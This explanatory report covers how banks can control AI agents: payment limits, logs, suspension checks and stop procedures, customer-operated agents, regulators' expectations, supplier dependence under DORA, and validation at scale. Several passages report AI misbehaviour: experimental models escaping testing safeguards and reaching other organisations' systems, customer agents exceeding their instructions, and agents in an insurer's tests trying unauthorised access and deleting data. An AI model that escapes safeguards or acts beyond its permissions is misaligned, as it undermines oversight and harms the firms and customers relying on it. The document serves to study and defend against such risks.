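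Real errors aren't independent. An agent that opens the wrong customer's file at step three will probably get most of the later steps wrong too. Because errors cluster, more tasks finish without any, so the 82% success rate may be too pessimistic, but the tasks that do fail may fail badly. If ordinary software checks the work between steps and corrects four out of five errors before the next step, the success rate rises to about 96%.

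The harm from an agent's mistake depends heavily on which step goes wrong. A bank can throw away a bad draft of a letter, but it can't take back the information once it has sent a customer someone else's bank statement. An agent can also repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone looks at a log.

Agents may also go beyond their task. In incidents made public by July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing safeguards and gained access to systems at OpenAI, the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that several large and mid-sized US banks responded by restricting their own agents. They are separating agents from critical systems, limiting how long they can run, blocking their access to passwords and records, and isolating test systems from the ones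 that run the bank. One source said the Hugging Face incident had made banks more hesitant to adopt the latest models. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* (2026) also reports the use of kill switches. Reuters' sources were anonymous, and only a few described each measure, so it's unclear how many banks have adopted all of them.

### Designing the controls for a refund agent

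Suppose a bank uses an agent to investigate disputed card payments. Customers dispute 1,000 payments a day, for example because a parcel never arrived. The agent reads the complaint, finds the payment, checks the shop's evidence, decides whether to refund the customer and writes to them. Of the 1,000 disputes, 900 are over payments of €200 or less. The agent grants 60% of these claims, with an average refund of €50, so it normally pays out €27,000 a day on them.

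The agent should have its own identity. If it used an employee's login, the bank couldn't tell its actions from the employee's, or cut off the agent without locking out the employee. For each dispute, the bank can also issue a new credential that expires when the case closes, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. But an agent with a valid login can still pay the wrong claim, because an identity only establishes who acted.

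That login should give access to as little as possible. The agent needs to see the disputed payment and the evidence, and it needs one tool that refunds the card used for the payment. If it can't choose another account, a thief who hides instructions in an uploaded receipt can't redirect the refund. This limit doesn't stop a customer who forges a receipt to get money back on their own card, because the agent is allowed to make that refund.

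The next control is a set of limits on amounts. Developers could write "never refund more than €200" in the agent's instructions, but a language model only usually follows its instructions. Ordinary software, placed between the agent and the payment system, can compare two numbers and block the refund every time. For this agent, the software might enforce four rules:

- A refund can't exceed the disputed payment.
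- Each dispute can get only one refund.
- The agent can't refund more than €200 without approval.
- The agent's refunds can't exceed €40,000 a day in total.

The one-refund rule guards against a common fault, in which the connection drops, the agent gets no confirmation and it sends the refund again. The daily limit caps losses from rarer, more expensive problems. If fraudsters found wording that the agent always accepted and filed 5,000 claims of €190 in a day, they could take €950,000 without the limit, but at most €40,000 with it. Refunds from all copies of the agent must count towards the same total. If the bank ran 20 copies and each kept its own count, they could pay out €800,000 a day.

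These limits would not catch an agent that began granting slightly too many refunds. If it granted 65% of claims instead of 60%, it would make 45 extra refunds a day, worth €2,250. The daily total would be €29,250, still well under the limit, and the bank would lose about €560,000 over 250 working days. Limits also don't protect customers whose claims the agent wrongly refuses, because a refusal moves no money.

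A person approves refunds above €200. Reviewing the 100 larger disputes each day takes 25 hours at 15 minutes each, or the work of about four people. Approval can catch an expensive mistake, although reviewers can miss some. The software should then pay exactly the approved amount, in case the agent changes it afterwards. Fraudsters who learn the threshold will keep their claims just below it.

The bank also needs complete logs. The agent's tools should write them, because the agent's own account of what it did may be wrong. For each action, the log should record the time, the credential, the data the agent retrieved, the exact request, the software's response, and the versions of the model and its instructions. Staff should store the logs where the agent can't alter them. Without logs, the bank couldn't work out which refunds to examine after a fault, but logs don't prevent failures or reliably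 show why the agent chose an action.

Automatic suspension handles faults that happen too quickly for staff to catch. The software could revoke the agent's credentials if it granted 75 or more of any 100 small claims, which is about an hour's work. At the normal rate of 60%, chance alone would trigger a suspension two or three times a year. If a fault pushed the rate to 80%, the check would have about a 90% chance of catching it within the first 100 claims. It would take five days on average to catch the slightly generous agent, which grants 65%. A second check, which suspends the agent if it grants 65% or more of a whole day's claims, would catch it in about two days. The bank should also set minimum thresholds, because a sudden fall in refunds may mean the agent is turning away people with good claims.

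In practice there would be more false alarms, since a parcel company's bad week could produce hundreds of justified claims. Neither check would detect a fault that leaves the overall rate at 60%, such as the agent granting bad claims and refusing an equal number of good ones. Only staff who reread individual cases would find it.

The bank can make refunds reversible by holding each one for two hours before the money leaves. Customers would hardly notice, and after a sudden fault, staff could cancel any refunds still waiting. This wouldn't help much with a slow fault. After two days of slightly generous decisions, the agent would have made 1,170 refunds, about 90 of them wrong. Reviewing them all at 15 minutes each would take roughly 290 hours and recover €4,500, so the bank would do better to let the customers keep the money. Wrongful refusals are easier to correct, because the bank can reopen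 the case and pay. For each tool it gives the agent, the bank should write down how to undo the tool's actions, and consider withholding the tool if they can't be undone.

Finally, staff must be able to do the work without the agent. Handling all 1,000 daily disputes by hand would take about 36 people. The bank could keep some staff in practice by sending them a random 5% of small claims, which would occupy fewer than two people and show whether their decisions differ from the agent's. Together with the four people who handle large claims, they could deal with 168 disputes a day. If the agent stopped, the backlog would grow by more than 800 a day, so the bank would also need trained employees elsewhere who could switch over. Some disputes can't wait, because EU law generally gives banks only until the end of the next business day to refund an unauthorised payment. Manual handling keeps the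 service going but brings back human errors.

### Why a stop button is not enough

A well-known case of automation without an effective stop happened long before AI agents. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had installed new trading software on only seven of the firm's eight servers. On the eighth, old code kept sending orders to the market without checking whether the customers' orders had already been filled. It made more than four million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

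The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million in 2013 and found several failures that would also matter for an AI agent. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any software that could block trades. Engineers trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

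A stop button would have helped Knight only if someone had known early enough what to stop. The automatic checks and payment limit stop the refund agent before a person has to understand what is happening.

The agent gets harder to stop as other work comes to depend on it. The call centre may read its notes to tell customers where their claims stand, the fraud team may use its findings to block dishonest shops, and the accounts department may need its records to recover money from shops. Stopping the agent then disrupts all three teams and leaves some cases half finished, for example with a refund paid but no letter sent, so the manager responsible will want to be fairly sure that something is wrong before stopping it.

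Suppose a fault could cost €40,000 over the rest of the day, and stopping the agent costs €20,000 in overtime, delays and compensation. Stopping then makes sense only if the chance of a real fault is above 50%. If trained staff can take over and the cost of stopping falls to €4,000, the threshold drops to 10%. A manual process that staff practise therefore lets a manager stop the agent on much weaker evidence. Some US banks seem to have reached the same conclusion. One of Reuters' sources said they are making backup plans to keep operations running if they have to shut an agent down.

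Stopping the refund agent in stages would be even less disruptive. The bank could first stop it from paying refunds but let it keep collecting evidence, so staff could take over cases with most of the work already done. But if the agent might be leaking data, the bank would have to cut off all its access.

### When customers send their own agents

All of these controls depend on the bank having set up the agent. But a customer can also give a personal AI agent their account password. The bank then sees what looks like an ordinary login, and the agent can do anything the customer could do in the account.

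In October 2026, JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab said within a week of each other that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Meta's Muse dozens of times a week. The banks still let authorised services read balances. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's executives called password sharing insecure and said customers could be liable if an agent with their credentials did something they didn't want. The bank was working on a safer way to give agents access.

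A few days later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that unvetted agents were getting into US bank accounts. According to EconoTimes' summary, customers had given the agents their passwords, some agents appeared to have exceeded their instructions, and some had phoned bank call centres. The evidence is weaker than the headlines suggested. The report relied on unnamed people, Reuters could not immediately verify it, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. The banks Axios named were responding to concerns about agents, and the report did not say that each had confirmed an incident.

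Banks are also changing their terms of service to deal with agents, but they struggle to tell agents from customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*. Even a good detector could flag many customers by mistake. Suppose agents make 10,000 of a bank's ten million daily logins. A detector that catches 90% of agent logins and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones would flag 9,000 agent logins and almost 50,000 human ones. If the bank blocked every flagged login, about 85% of the blocked logins would be human.

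Letting the customer's agent identify itself would be safer. The bank could give the agent a separate credential that the customer can cancel at any time. This credential would allow it to view the account, or perhaps to pay existing payees up to €100 a day. The bank could then log what the agent does and suspend it without locking the customer out. View-only access, which some banks already allow, is the most cautious option. It prevents an agent from making payments, but not from leaking the account data.

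Banks also have commercial reasons for caution. PYMNTS notes that JPMorgan is building its own automatic cash sweep and Schwab is rolling out a tool called Charley, so both stand to gain if customers can't use a competitor's agent. A bank can easily defend a ban on password sharing on security grounds, but that argument would be harder to believe if the bank also refused to offer any safer form of access.

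Nobody has settled who pays when an agent makes a payment that the customer didn't intend. Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers. In June 2026, the US congressman Bill Foster asked whether the law was clear enough for when "a payment goes off the rails", in remarks the Bank Policy Institute published as *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). Limits on payment amounts would at least keep most of these disputes small.

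### What the FCA expects

The FCA addressed both kinds of agent in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November. Companies that build personal agents may need its authorisation, and calling themselves technology providers doesn't exempt them, as Stan (2026) notes in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*. The question of authorisation becomes pressing when an agent goes beyond giving information and starts moving money, arranging loans or making investment decisions. A company whose budgeting tool gains such abilities in an update could therefore need authorisation. The FCA says it will step in, if necessary, where companies offer regulated services without permission.

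Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that banks should prepare for customers who use agents to act for them. Banks need to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent is allowed to do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. This position is compatible with both the US banks' ban and limited access.

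A bank and its senior managers are accountable for the bank's own agents, as they are for its other AI. They must show they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls it needs in real time and under stress. The existing Consumer Duty also requires them to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm. On 30 November, the FCA said agents need clear limits to protect consumers, as O'Hanlon reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026).

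The accounts of these expectations give no figures for payment limits or for how quickly a bank must be able to stop an agent. That is reasonable, because a limit suitable for refunds would not work for trading. But it means a bank has to justify the figures it chooses, and the requirement to cope with stress is harder to meet than it looks.

Suppose a large online shop collapses and the refund agent's bank gets ten times the usual number of disputes. If the agent still grants 60% of small claims, it will pay out €30,000 an hour and reach its daily limit after 80 minutes. The limit, which protects the bank against fraud, would then delay refunds to thousands of honest customers, and the six practised staff could not handle the remaining claims. The bank should decide in advance who can raise the limit, by how much and after what checks. That person should work outside the disputes team, which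 will be under pressure to clear the queue. They should also read a sample of the new claims before raising the limit, because a wave of fraud would cause a similar surge.

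## What can a bank control when an outside company supplies the model?

The bank's own software enforces the refund agent's payment limits, so they work with any language model. But an outside supplier decides what data to train its model on, when to replace it and whether to keep selling it. Even after testing its agent thoroughly, a bank may not know whether the agent will be using the same model next month.

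### The companies behind one product

Suppose the bank bought the refund agent from a software vendor instead of building it. The vendor's product sends each dispute to a language model owned by an AI developer, which runs the model on computers rented from a cloud company. The bank has a contract only with the vendor.

The bank can see the product's settings, its decisions and whatever logs the vendor provides. It can test the product on old disputes, adjust some thresholds and turn it off. But it probably can't read the instructions the vendor gives the model, and a one-sentence change to them could affect hundreds of refunds.

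The bank knows less about the developer. It can read what the developer publishes about the model, but it can't choose the version, and it can test the model only through the vendor's product. If the agent starts refusing good claims, the bank may be unable to tell whether the vendor rewrote its instructions or the developer updated the model. The bank may see only the cloud company's security certificate and the region where the data is stored. It can't move the model to other machines or test what happens when the cloud company's machines fail. To stop using either company, the bank has to turn off the whole product.

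Each extra company also adds a possible point of failure. If all three are available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the agent is down for about 26 hours a year, compared with nine if it depended on only one of them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for how financial firms manage IT risk. In the first annual report on incidents under DORA, third parties caused a third of IT failures, according to Walker (2026) in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. That figure covers all IT, not just AI, and depends partly on how much IT banks buy from suppliers, so it doesn't show that suppliers are less reliable than banks.

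Some of these failures start at companies the bank has never dealt with. On 18 November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, cut many users off from ChatGPT. Machado noted that DORA requires banks to analyse such risks before they sign a contract, and to keep track of the subcontractors behind their critical services. For the refund agent, the bank would have to ask the vendor to name the developer and the cloud company, and to give notice before replacing either.

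### Four ways to get a model

A bank can buy a finished product, connect to a developer's model over the internet, or use the model through its own account with a cloud company. It can also download an open-weight model, whose internal numbers are public, and run it itself. The table shows what a bank can typically do in each case, though contracts vary.

| | Reached over the internet | Hosted in the bank's cloud account | Open-weight, run by the bank | Built into bought software |
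|---|---|---|---|---|
| See | Inputs, outputs and the developer's documents | The same, plus its own access and network logs | Also the model's internal calculations | The product's output and the vendor's logs |
| Test | Answers, within the developer's terms | Answers, on similar terms | Anything | The product as a whole |
| Change | Instructions, and the choice among versions on offer | The same, plus where the data goes | Everything, including further training | Settings that the vendor offers |
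| Switch off | Its connection to the model | Its connection to the model | The model | The product, and sometimes only its AI features |
| Who can withdraw a version | Developer | Developer or cloud company | Only the bank | Vendor or developer |

Hosting a model in the bank's cloud account gives the bank more control over its data but little more over the model. Banks have commercial as well as legal reasons to protect their data. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that banks fear the knowledge they share with model developers could help train future competitors. A contract can forbid a developer to train on the bank's data, but the bank would struggle to verify that the developer complied. If the bank runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it doesn't have to send the developer any data.

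An open-weight model gives the bank the most control, but also the most work. The bank needs suitable chips, engineers on call at night and people to fix security faults, and the model may make more mistakes than the best closed ones. The bank usually can't see the training data, so its validators can examine every number in the model and still not know whether it was trained on lending rules that have since been repealed. If the bank runs the model on rented computers, it still depends on a cloud company.

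A bank has the least control over AI built into software it buys, and this is also the kind of AI it can most easily acquire by accident. A vendor can add an AI feature in a routine update to a product the bank approved years ago. Because the bank never chose to buy a model, nobody enters it in the inventory. The bank can guard against this by requiring vendors to notify it of any new AI feature and let it keep the feature turned off.

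Developers may also limit adversarial testing, because their terms may forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. These tests look like attacks, so automated abuse checks may suspend the bank's account, which would take the live chat assistant offline if it uses the same account. The bank should get written permission first and run such tests from a separate account.

### One version change, from notice to rollback

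Suppose the bank's chat assistant uses a model over the internet, and the developer gives 90 days' notice that it will withdraw the current version. The bank checks its inventory to find every system that uses that version. Staff test the assistant by putting 3,000 new questions to both the old version and its replacement. Grading the 6,000 replies at five minutes each takes 500 hours, or about seven working days for ten people.

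If the old version fails on two questions and the new one fails on ten others, the new version is probably worse for this job. Two equally reliable versions would produce a result at least this bad for the new one only about 2% of the time. At these failure rates, a million conversations would include about 3,300 failures with the new version, compared with 670 with the old one.

The staff find that most of the new failures concern early repayment, because the new version interprets one of the instructions differently. They rewrite that instruction and try another 3,000 questions, which take 250 hours to grade. This time the new version fails only once, so they approve it.

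If all this takes 50 days, the bank can spend the remaining 40 moving customers across gradually. It might start with 5% of conversations, or about 960 a week. If complaints rise, staff can return everyone to the old version by changing one setting, but only until day 90, when the old version is withdrawn. A bank that starts testing on day 40 finishes on the last day of the notice period and has no chance to roll back, so the length of the notice is worth negotiating.

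If a bank buys software that includes the model, the developer notifies the software vendor, which may move all its customers to the new version on the same day. If the vendor took 60 days to pass on the notice, the bank would have 30 days to do 50 days' work.

Developers can change some things without notice. A developer may let customers stay on a version identified by its date but also offer a general name that always points to the newest version, so a bank using that name can be switched without warning. The developer can also alter the filters around a model without changing the version number. The bank can watch for such changes by asking the model the same 200 difficult questions every day. If the number of failures jumps from ten to 30, something has changed. But a sample this small would almost certainly miss a rise in rare failures.

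### Could the bank move to another supplier?

If the new version can't pass the tests, or the supplier closes down or triples its price, the bank has to change suppliers. It could keep its lists of what a good reply must contain, which don't depend on the model, and the refund agent's payment limits and logs, which belong to the bank. The instructions would work less well with a new model, because staff tuned them to the old one's quirks.

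Staff habits are harder to adapt to a new model. Reviewers who have spent a year with one model know which mistakes it tends to make, and they may miss the different mistakes a new one makes. After the switch, the bank should measure again what share of mistakes they catch. The new supplier also has to pass security and legal checks, which can take longer than the technical work.

Suppose a bank would need six months to replace the assistant's model, but only one month if it kept a second model tested and under contract. Staff would answer customers until the replacement was ready. At six minutes each, a million conversations a year take 100,000 hours, so having the backup would save five months of that work, or about 42,000 hours. Testing the backup every quarter would take about 1,000 hours a year, so it would save time on average if the chance of having to replace the model were above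 about 2.4% a year. For an internal tool that handles 10,000 six-minute tasks a year, the backup would save only about 420 hours, so the bank would do better to accept the risk and have staff take over if necessary.

The calculation assumes that the second model would still work when the first one fails. But both could easily run on the same cloud company's computers, since three suppliers dominate the cloud market, and one outage could then stop them both. The bank may also have too few good models to choose from, and if a large developer failed, other banks would be trying to switch models at the same time.

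Machado urged banks to rely less on cloud companies' proprietary technology and to keep tested contingency options for the cloud services that support critical functions. In October 2026, the EU's banking regulator issued guidelines for large banks on what to do when an important IT provider has an outage or a supplier can no longer provide a critical service, according to *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms* (Hodge, 2026).

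A bank can realistically switch models when an assistant has a narrow job and a good set of tests, provided the bank has weeks or months to do it. If a supplier fails suddenly, only staff or a backup that is already running can take over. If the model is built into bought software, the bank usually can't replace it without replacing the vendor, which could take several years if the product also holds years of customer records.

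### What DORA lets a bank demand

DORA deals with suppliers partly through banks' contracts. For services that support critical or important functions, the contract must give the bank, anyone it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" (text of the law reproduced by Springlex, 2022). They may copy important documents on site, and the supplier can't use other contracts or its own policies to obstruct them. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the bank and supplier can agree on another form of assurance.

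The law also requires exit terms. The supplier of a critical service has to keep providing it for an adequate transition period while the bank moves elsewhere. A bank must also be able to end a contract if the arrangement prevents the authorities from supervising the bank effectively.

These terms are strong, but a bank could struggle to get an AI developer to agree to them. The law requires the bank to obtain them, so a developer that refuses loses a customer but doesn't break this part of the law. A large bank may be able to insist, but a small one may be offered standard terms and have to either accept less than the law requires or go without the model. In the refund example, the bank's contract is with the vendor, which can't grant access to the developer's systems unless it has obtained that right from the developer.

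It's also unclear how much of a model an audit would reveal. DORA focuses on keeping IT services secure and running. Its list of contract terms doesn't include training data or a model's internal numbers, so a developer could argue that an inspector may check who can change the model but not what it learned from. Even with full access, the bank wouldn't learn how often the assistant misstates a fee.

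The terms apply in full only to critical or important functions. A bank that classifies its chat assistant as a convenience gets weaker rights, even if the assistant handles a million conversations a year. Banks have some incentive to choose the lower classification because it requires less negotiation.

### Suppliers' objections, and pooled audits

Suppliers have good reasons for limiting access. A stolen copy of a model can't be recalled, and each outsider given access to the systems that hold it adds to the risk of theft. Training methods are trade secrets that a competitor would pay for. Inspectors might also see other customers' data.

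Another objection is the staff time that separate audits would take. Suppose a developer has 1,000 financial customers, each customer audits it once a year, and each audit takes 100 hours of the developer's staff time. The audits would take 100,000 hours a year, or the work of about 60 people, and many of the customers would ask the same questions.

A pooled audit, in which several banks share one team of auditors, removes most of that work. If the 1,000 customers formed 20 groups of 50 and each audit took three times as long, the developer would spend 6,000 hours a year on audits, which is the work of fewer than four people. The banks would also get a deeper inspection than most could afford alone. The EU's technical standard on contracts allows this. Springlex's *Article 8 Contractual clauses* lists audits by the bank or a firm it appoints, as well as pooled audits and pooled testing, including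 simulated attacks that copy real attackers' methods.

Pooled audits also answer some of the other objections. One vetted team is less of a security risk than 1,000 teams, and it can examine the supplier's secrets under a confidentiality agreement and report only its conclusions. But each bank must then trust auditors it chose jointly with other banks, and if those auditors miss a fault, all 50 banks miss it.

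A supplier can also show its customers certificates and audit reports that it has paid for. The EU standard allows banks to use these but not to rely on them alone over time. Most firms in the UK survey relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances for third-party AI. An EU bank that did the same for a critical service would have trouble meeting the standard.

UK authorities and firms have tried to agree in advance who is responsible for what. Breeden's (2026) letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, describes a Shared Responsibility Model produced by a joint industry taskforce. It gives AI suppliers and financial firms an agreed starting point for dividing up security work. That should leave fewer security tasks that each side assumes the other is doing, but the framework does not cover whether an AI model's answers are right.

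Banks could sensibly pool their checks on whatever is the same for all of them, such as the developer's security, incident handling and process for releasing new versions. Each bank would still have to test how the model performs with its own products and customers.

### Which suppliers do authorities oversee directly?

Some suppliers matter to so many financial firms that authorities now oversee them directly. Under DORA, the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets can designate a supplier as critical. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they chose the first group by collecting the registers of IT contracts that financial firms must keep, then assessing how important each supplier was to the financial system, whether it supported critical functions and how easily firms could replace it.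 Suppliers could respond before the final decision.

The registers could understate the importance of AI developers. For example, 100 banks might buy software from different vendors that all use the same model. The banks' contracts would name the vendors, so the authorities would see the model's developer only if the banks had traced the vendors' subcontractors.

ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, SAP and Bloomberg, along with consultancies, telecoms companies and data centre operators. No company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is on the list. Google develops models, but the list names its cloud company.

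Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, the joint director of oversight under DORA, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework, but there is no timetable.

Until then, the authorities can scrutinise developers indirectly. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that they could examine a designated company's suppliers more closely through how it handles subcontracting. If a bank uses a developer's model through a designated cloud company, the overseer could ask that company how it would cope if the developer withdrew. This does little for a bank that connects directly to the developer's own service.

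Designation lets the lead overseer request information, investigate, inspect and make recommendations. The overseer can fine a company that refuses to cooperate, but its recommendations are not binding. If a company ignores one, a bank's supervisor can, as a last resort, make the bank suspend its use of the service. A supervisor would hesitate to do that if it could stop the bank's payments, so the threat works best where banks have a tested alternative. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over American cloud companies, although the list includes some of those companies' EU subsidiaries.

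The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury decides which companies to designate, usually on the regulators' recommendation, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee them. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Again, none of the nine is a specialist AI developer.

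In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The government has designated cloud companies but not AI developers. Breeden's letter confirmed that an AI supplier could qualify if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. HM Treasury expects about six months to pass between a recommendation and a decision (*Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties*, 2024), so even a recommendation made this month would probably not take effect before June 2027.

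Designating an AI developer as a critical third party would help a bank with only some of its problems. The UK regime covers the resilience of specific services, not a company's whole business. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says designated companies must manage the risks to those services and communicate openly with regulators and customers, especially during major incidents. That could give banks better warning of outages and perhaps longer notice before the developer withdraws a version of its model. Designation wouldn't show that the new version answers questions about loans correctly, and banks would remain responsible for how they use it.

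Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, US federal banking agencies can regulate and examine certain services that another company performs for a bank as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. The agencies don't need to designate the supplier first. The bank must tell its agency about the arrangement within 30 days.

How far this power extends to AI developers is less certain. The Act refers to services such as posting deposits, preparing statements and other "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". A vendor that processes refunds for a bank seems to fit that description. A developer that sells the vendor a general-purpose model, and may not know which bank's disputes the model processes, is a less clear case.

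## Do the controls still work when a bank runs hundreds of AI systems?

Ten people can test a new version of one chat assistant in about seven working days. A bank with 1,200 AI systems can't give each of them that much attention, even if every one is as reliable as the assistant. Monitoring also creates work when nothing is wrong. Suppose software checks each of the 1,200 systems for drift once a month and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks. Staff then have to investigate 144 false alarms a year. If 2% of the systems develop a real fault each year and the software catches them all, only 24 of the 168 alarms are real, and busy staff may start closing alarms without investigating them.

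### Finding every system

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a June 2026 consultation draft, describes what a bank might record about each use of AI: approved and prohibited uses, the people accountable, test results, and the other systems and suppliers the AI depends on. Some large international banks keep their inventories in dedicated software that tracks approvals and connections between models. Some banks that use less AI keep theirs in spreadsheets. A spreadsheet can hold 1,200 entries, but it doesn't flag those that are out of date.

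The bank also has to decide whether to list its AI systems by model or by use. If one department uses a language model to write meeting notes and another uses the same model to decide complaints, a list of models would combine both uses in one entry and not show that deciding complaints needs much stricter checks. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* recommends deciding what to include based on how a system is used, and reports that 32% of the European banks it surveyed had updated their definition of a model to cover the risks of generative AI.

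Tools that staff adopt without permission, which the FSB calls "shadow AI", are the hardest to list. A loan officer who pastes an applicant's bank statements into a chatbot on her own phone is using a lending tool that nobody will validate. She can also use an approved tool in a way the inventory doesn't record, such as by asking an assistant approved for summarising documents which applicants to refuse. Some firms in the FSB's case studies restrict staff to specified tools on prescribed platforms, which at least lets them keep logs. But staff have good reason to use other tools if the permitted ones are poor or a new one takes six months to approve.

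A bank can estimate how many AI systems its inventory has missed by making a second list from other records, such as software invoices and network traffic to AI suppliers. Suppose the inventory has 900 systems and the second list has 400, of which 300, or three quarters, are also in the inventory. If the inventory includes the same share of all the bank's systems, the bank has about 1,200, and about 200 are on neither list. The true total is probably higher, because a chatbot on a personal phone is unlikely to appear on either list.

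An opinion article in CDO Magazine, based only on one practitioner's experience, names four weaknesses behind bank examiners' most serious findings and puts an incomplete inventory first.

### Systems that pass their own tests and fail together

As a bank adds AI systems, more people usually become responsible for them. In McKinsey's survey, a central team developed all generative AI and agents at 25% of banks, individual departments did so at 32%, and the rest split the work. The FSB describes a global bank that found that letting departments develop AI separately had limits, and created a central group reporting to the chief executive. A central group can apply the same standards everywhere, but it knows less about each department's work than the department does. Machado warned that when AI projects multiply without a clear strategy, controls become inconsistent and hidden risks build up.

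Split ownership can do the most damage where one system's output becomes another's input. Suppose three departments each own a system that handles applications for the €10,000 loans:

- Operations owns a language model that reads payslips and records monthly income. It gets 98% of them right. For the other 2%, mostly from people paid daily, it leaves the field blank instead of guessing, as its developers intended.
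- The lending unit owns the credit model. In its training data, a blank income usually meant a long-standing customer whose salary the bank could already see. Those customers rarely defaulted, so the model treats a blank as a good sign.
- The fraud team owns a model that compares the income an applicant states with the figure from the payslip. If that figure is blank, the model has nothing to compare and raises no alert.

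All three departments' systems pass their own tests. The credit model passes on loans held back from training because blanks meant the same thing in those loans as in the training data. But an applicant who is paid daily may now get an estimated default risk of 4% when the true risk is 12%. The bank then expects to earn €336 on a loan that loses €192 on average. If 1,000 of its 50,000 loans a year go to such applicants, it loses about €192,000 a year on those loans. Testing each system more thoroughly on its own data wouldn't reveal the fault.

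A small error can also become important when another department reuses an output. For *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) built an artificial credit scorecard and planted faults in it. One fault put borrowers with a credit utilisation of exactly 80% in the wrong group, which made their estimated default risk 4.6 percentage points too low. A test that compared only decisions would have missed the fault, because those borrowers were refused either way. By the scorecard's formula, the estimate was about 11% when it should have been about 16%. If another department used that estimate for a credit card with a 12% cut-off, the bank would approve people it meant to refuse.

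A bank with 1,200 systems has 719,400 possible pairs, far too many to test. But if each system passes its output to two others, there are only 2,400 connections. At half a day each, checking them would occupy five or six people for a year. They would check that the owners of each connected pair of systems mean the same thing by a blank, a date or a unit, and then follow some applications from payslip to decision. After that, anyone who changes a system should have to warn the owners of the systems that use its output.

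It is harder to map the connections between agents. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that an agent may call other agents and take different steps for the same request, so a list of connections made at registration can soon be wrong. The bank has to build its map from logs of what the agents actually called. Agents may also try to access systems they aren't authorised to use. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) recounts tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate agents into trying this, and one agent tried to delete data files. The case comes from the final version of the FSB's report, published in October, which added material on agents and documentation and whose practices remain voluntary.

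### How many validators would it take?

Suppose full validation takes 15 working days per system and a validator works 220 days a year.

| Work | Days a year | People |
|---|---|---|
| Full validation of all 1,200 systems | 18,000 | 82 |
| Five-day reviews, if a third of systems change materially each quarter | 8,000 | 36 |
| Full validation of the riskiest 120 and a two-day check of the other 1,080 | 3,960 | 18 |

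The bank needs 118 people if it fully validates every system and reviews every material change. Sorting systems by risk reduces the validation staff to 18, but if every change still gets a five-day review, the total is 54, two thirds of whom work on changes. If the bank spends five days on changes to the riskiest systems and half a day on the rest, it needs about seven people for changes, or 25 in all.

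Peak workloads are higher than these averages. If 300 of the systems use the same supplier's language model and the supplier withdraws a version with 90 days' notice, the bank has to review all 300 in that time. At five days each, the reviews would take 1,500 days of work. One validator works about 54 days in that period, so the bank would need 28 validators doing nothing else, and a team of 25 couldn't finish in time.

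Reusing components can reduce validation work. The FSB reports that some banks review an agent once, certify it for use within defined limits and then deploy it for several purposes. Suppose the bank built its 1,080 less risky systems from 50 shared components. Fully validating the components would take 750 days, and a one-day check of each use would take another 1,080. The total of 1,830 days is a little less than the 2,160 needed for separate two-day checks, and validators would examine the components much more closely. But a component that works well in one place can fail in another, as the payslip reader did, and any fault the validators miss will affect every system built on that component.

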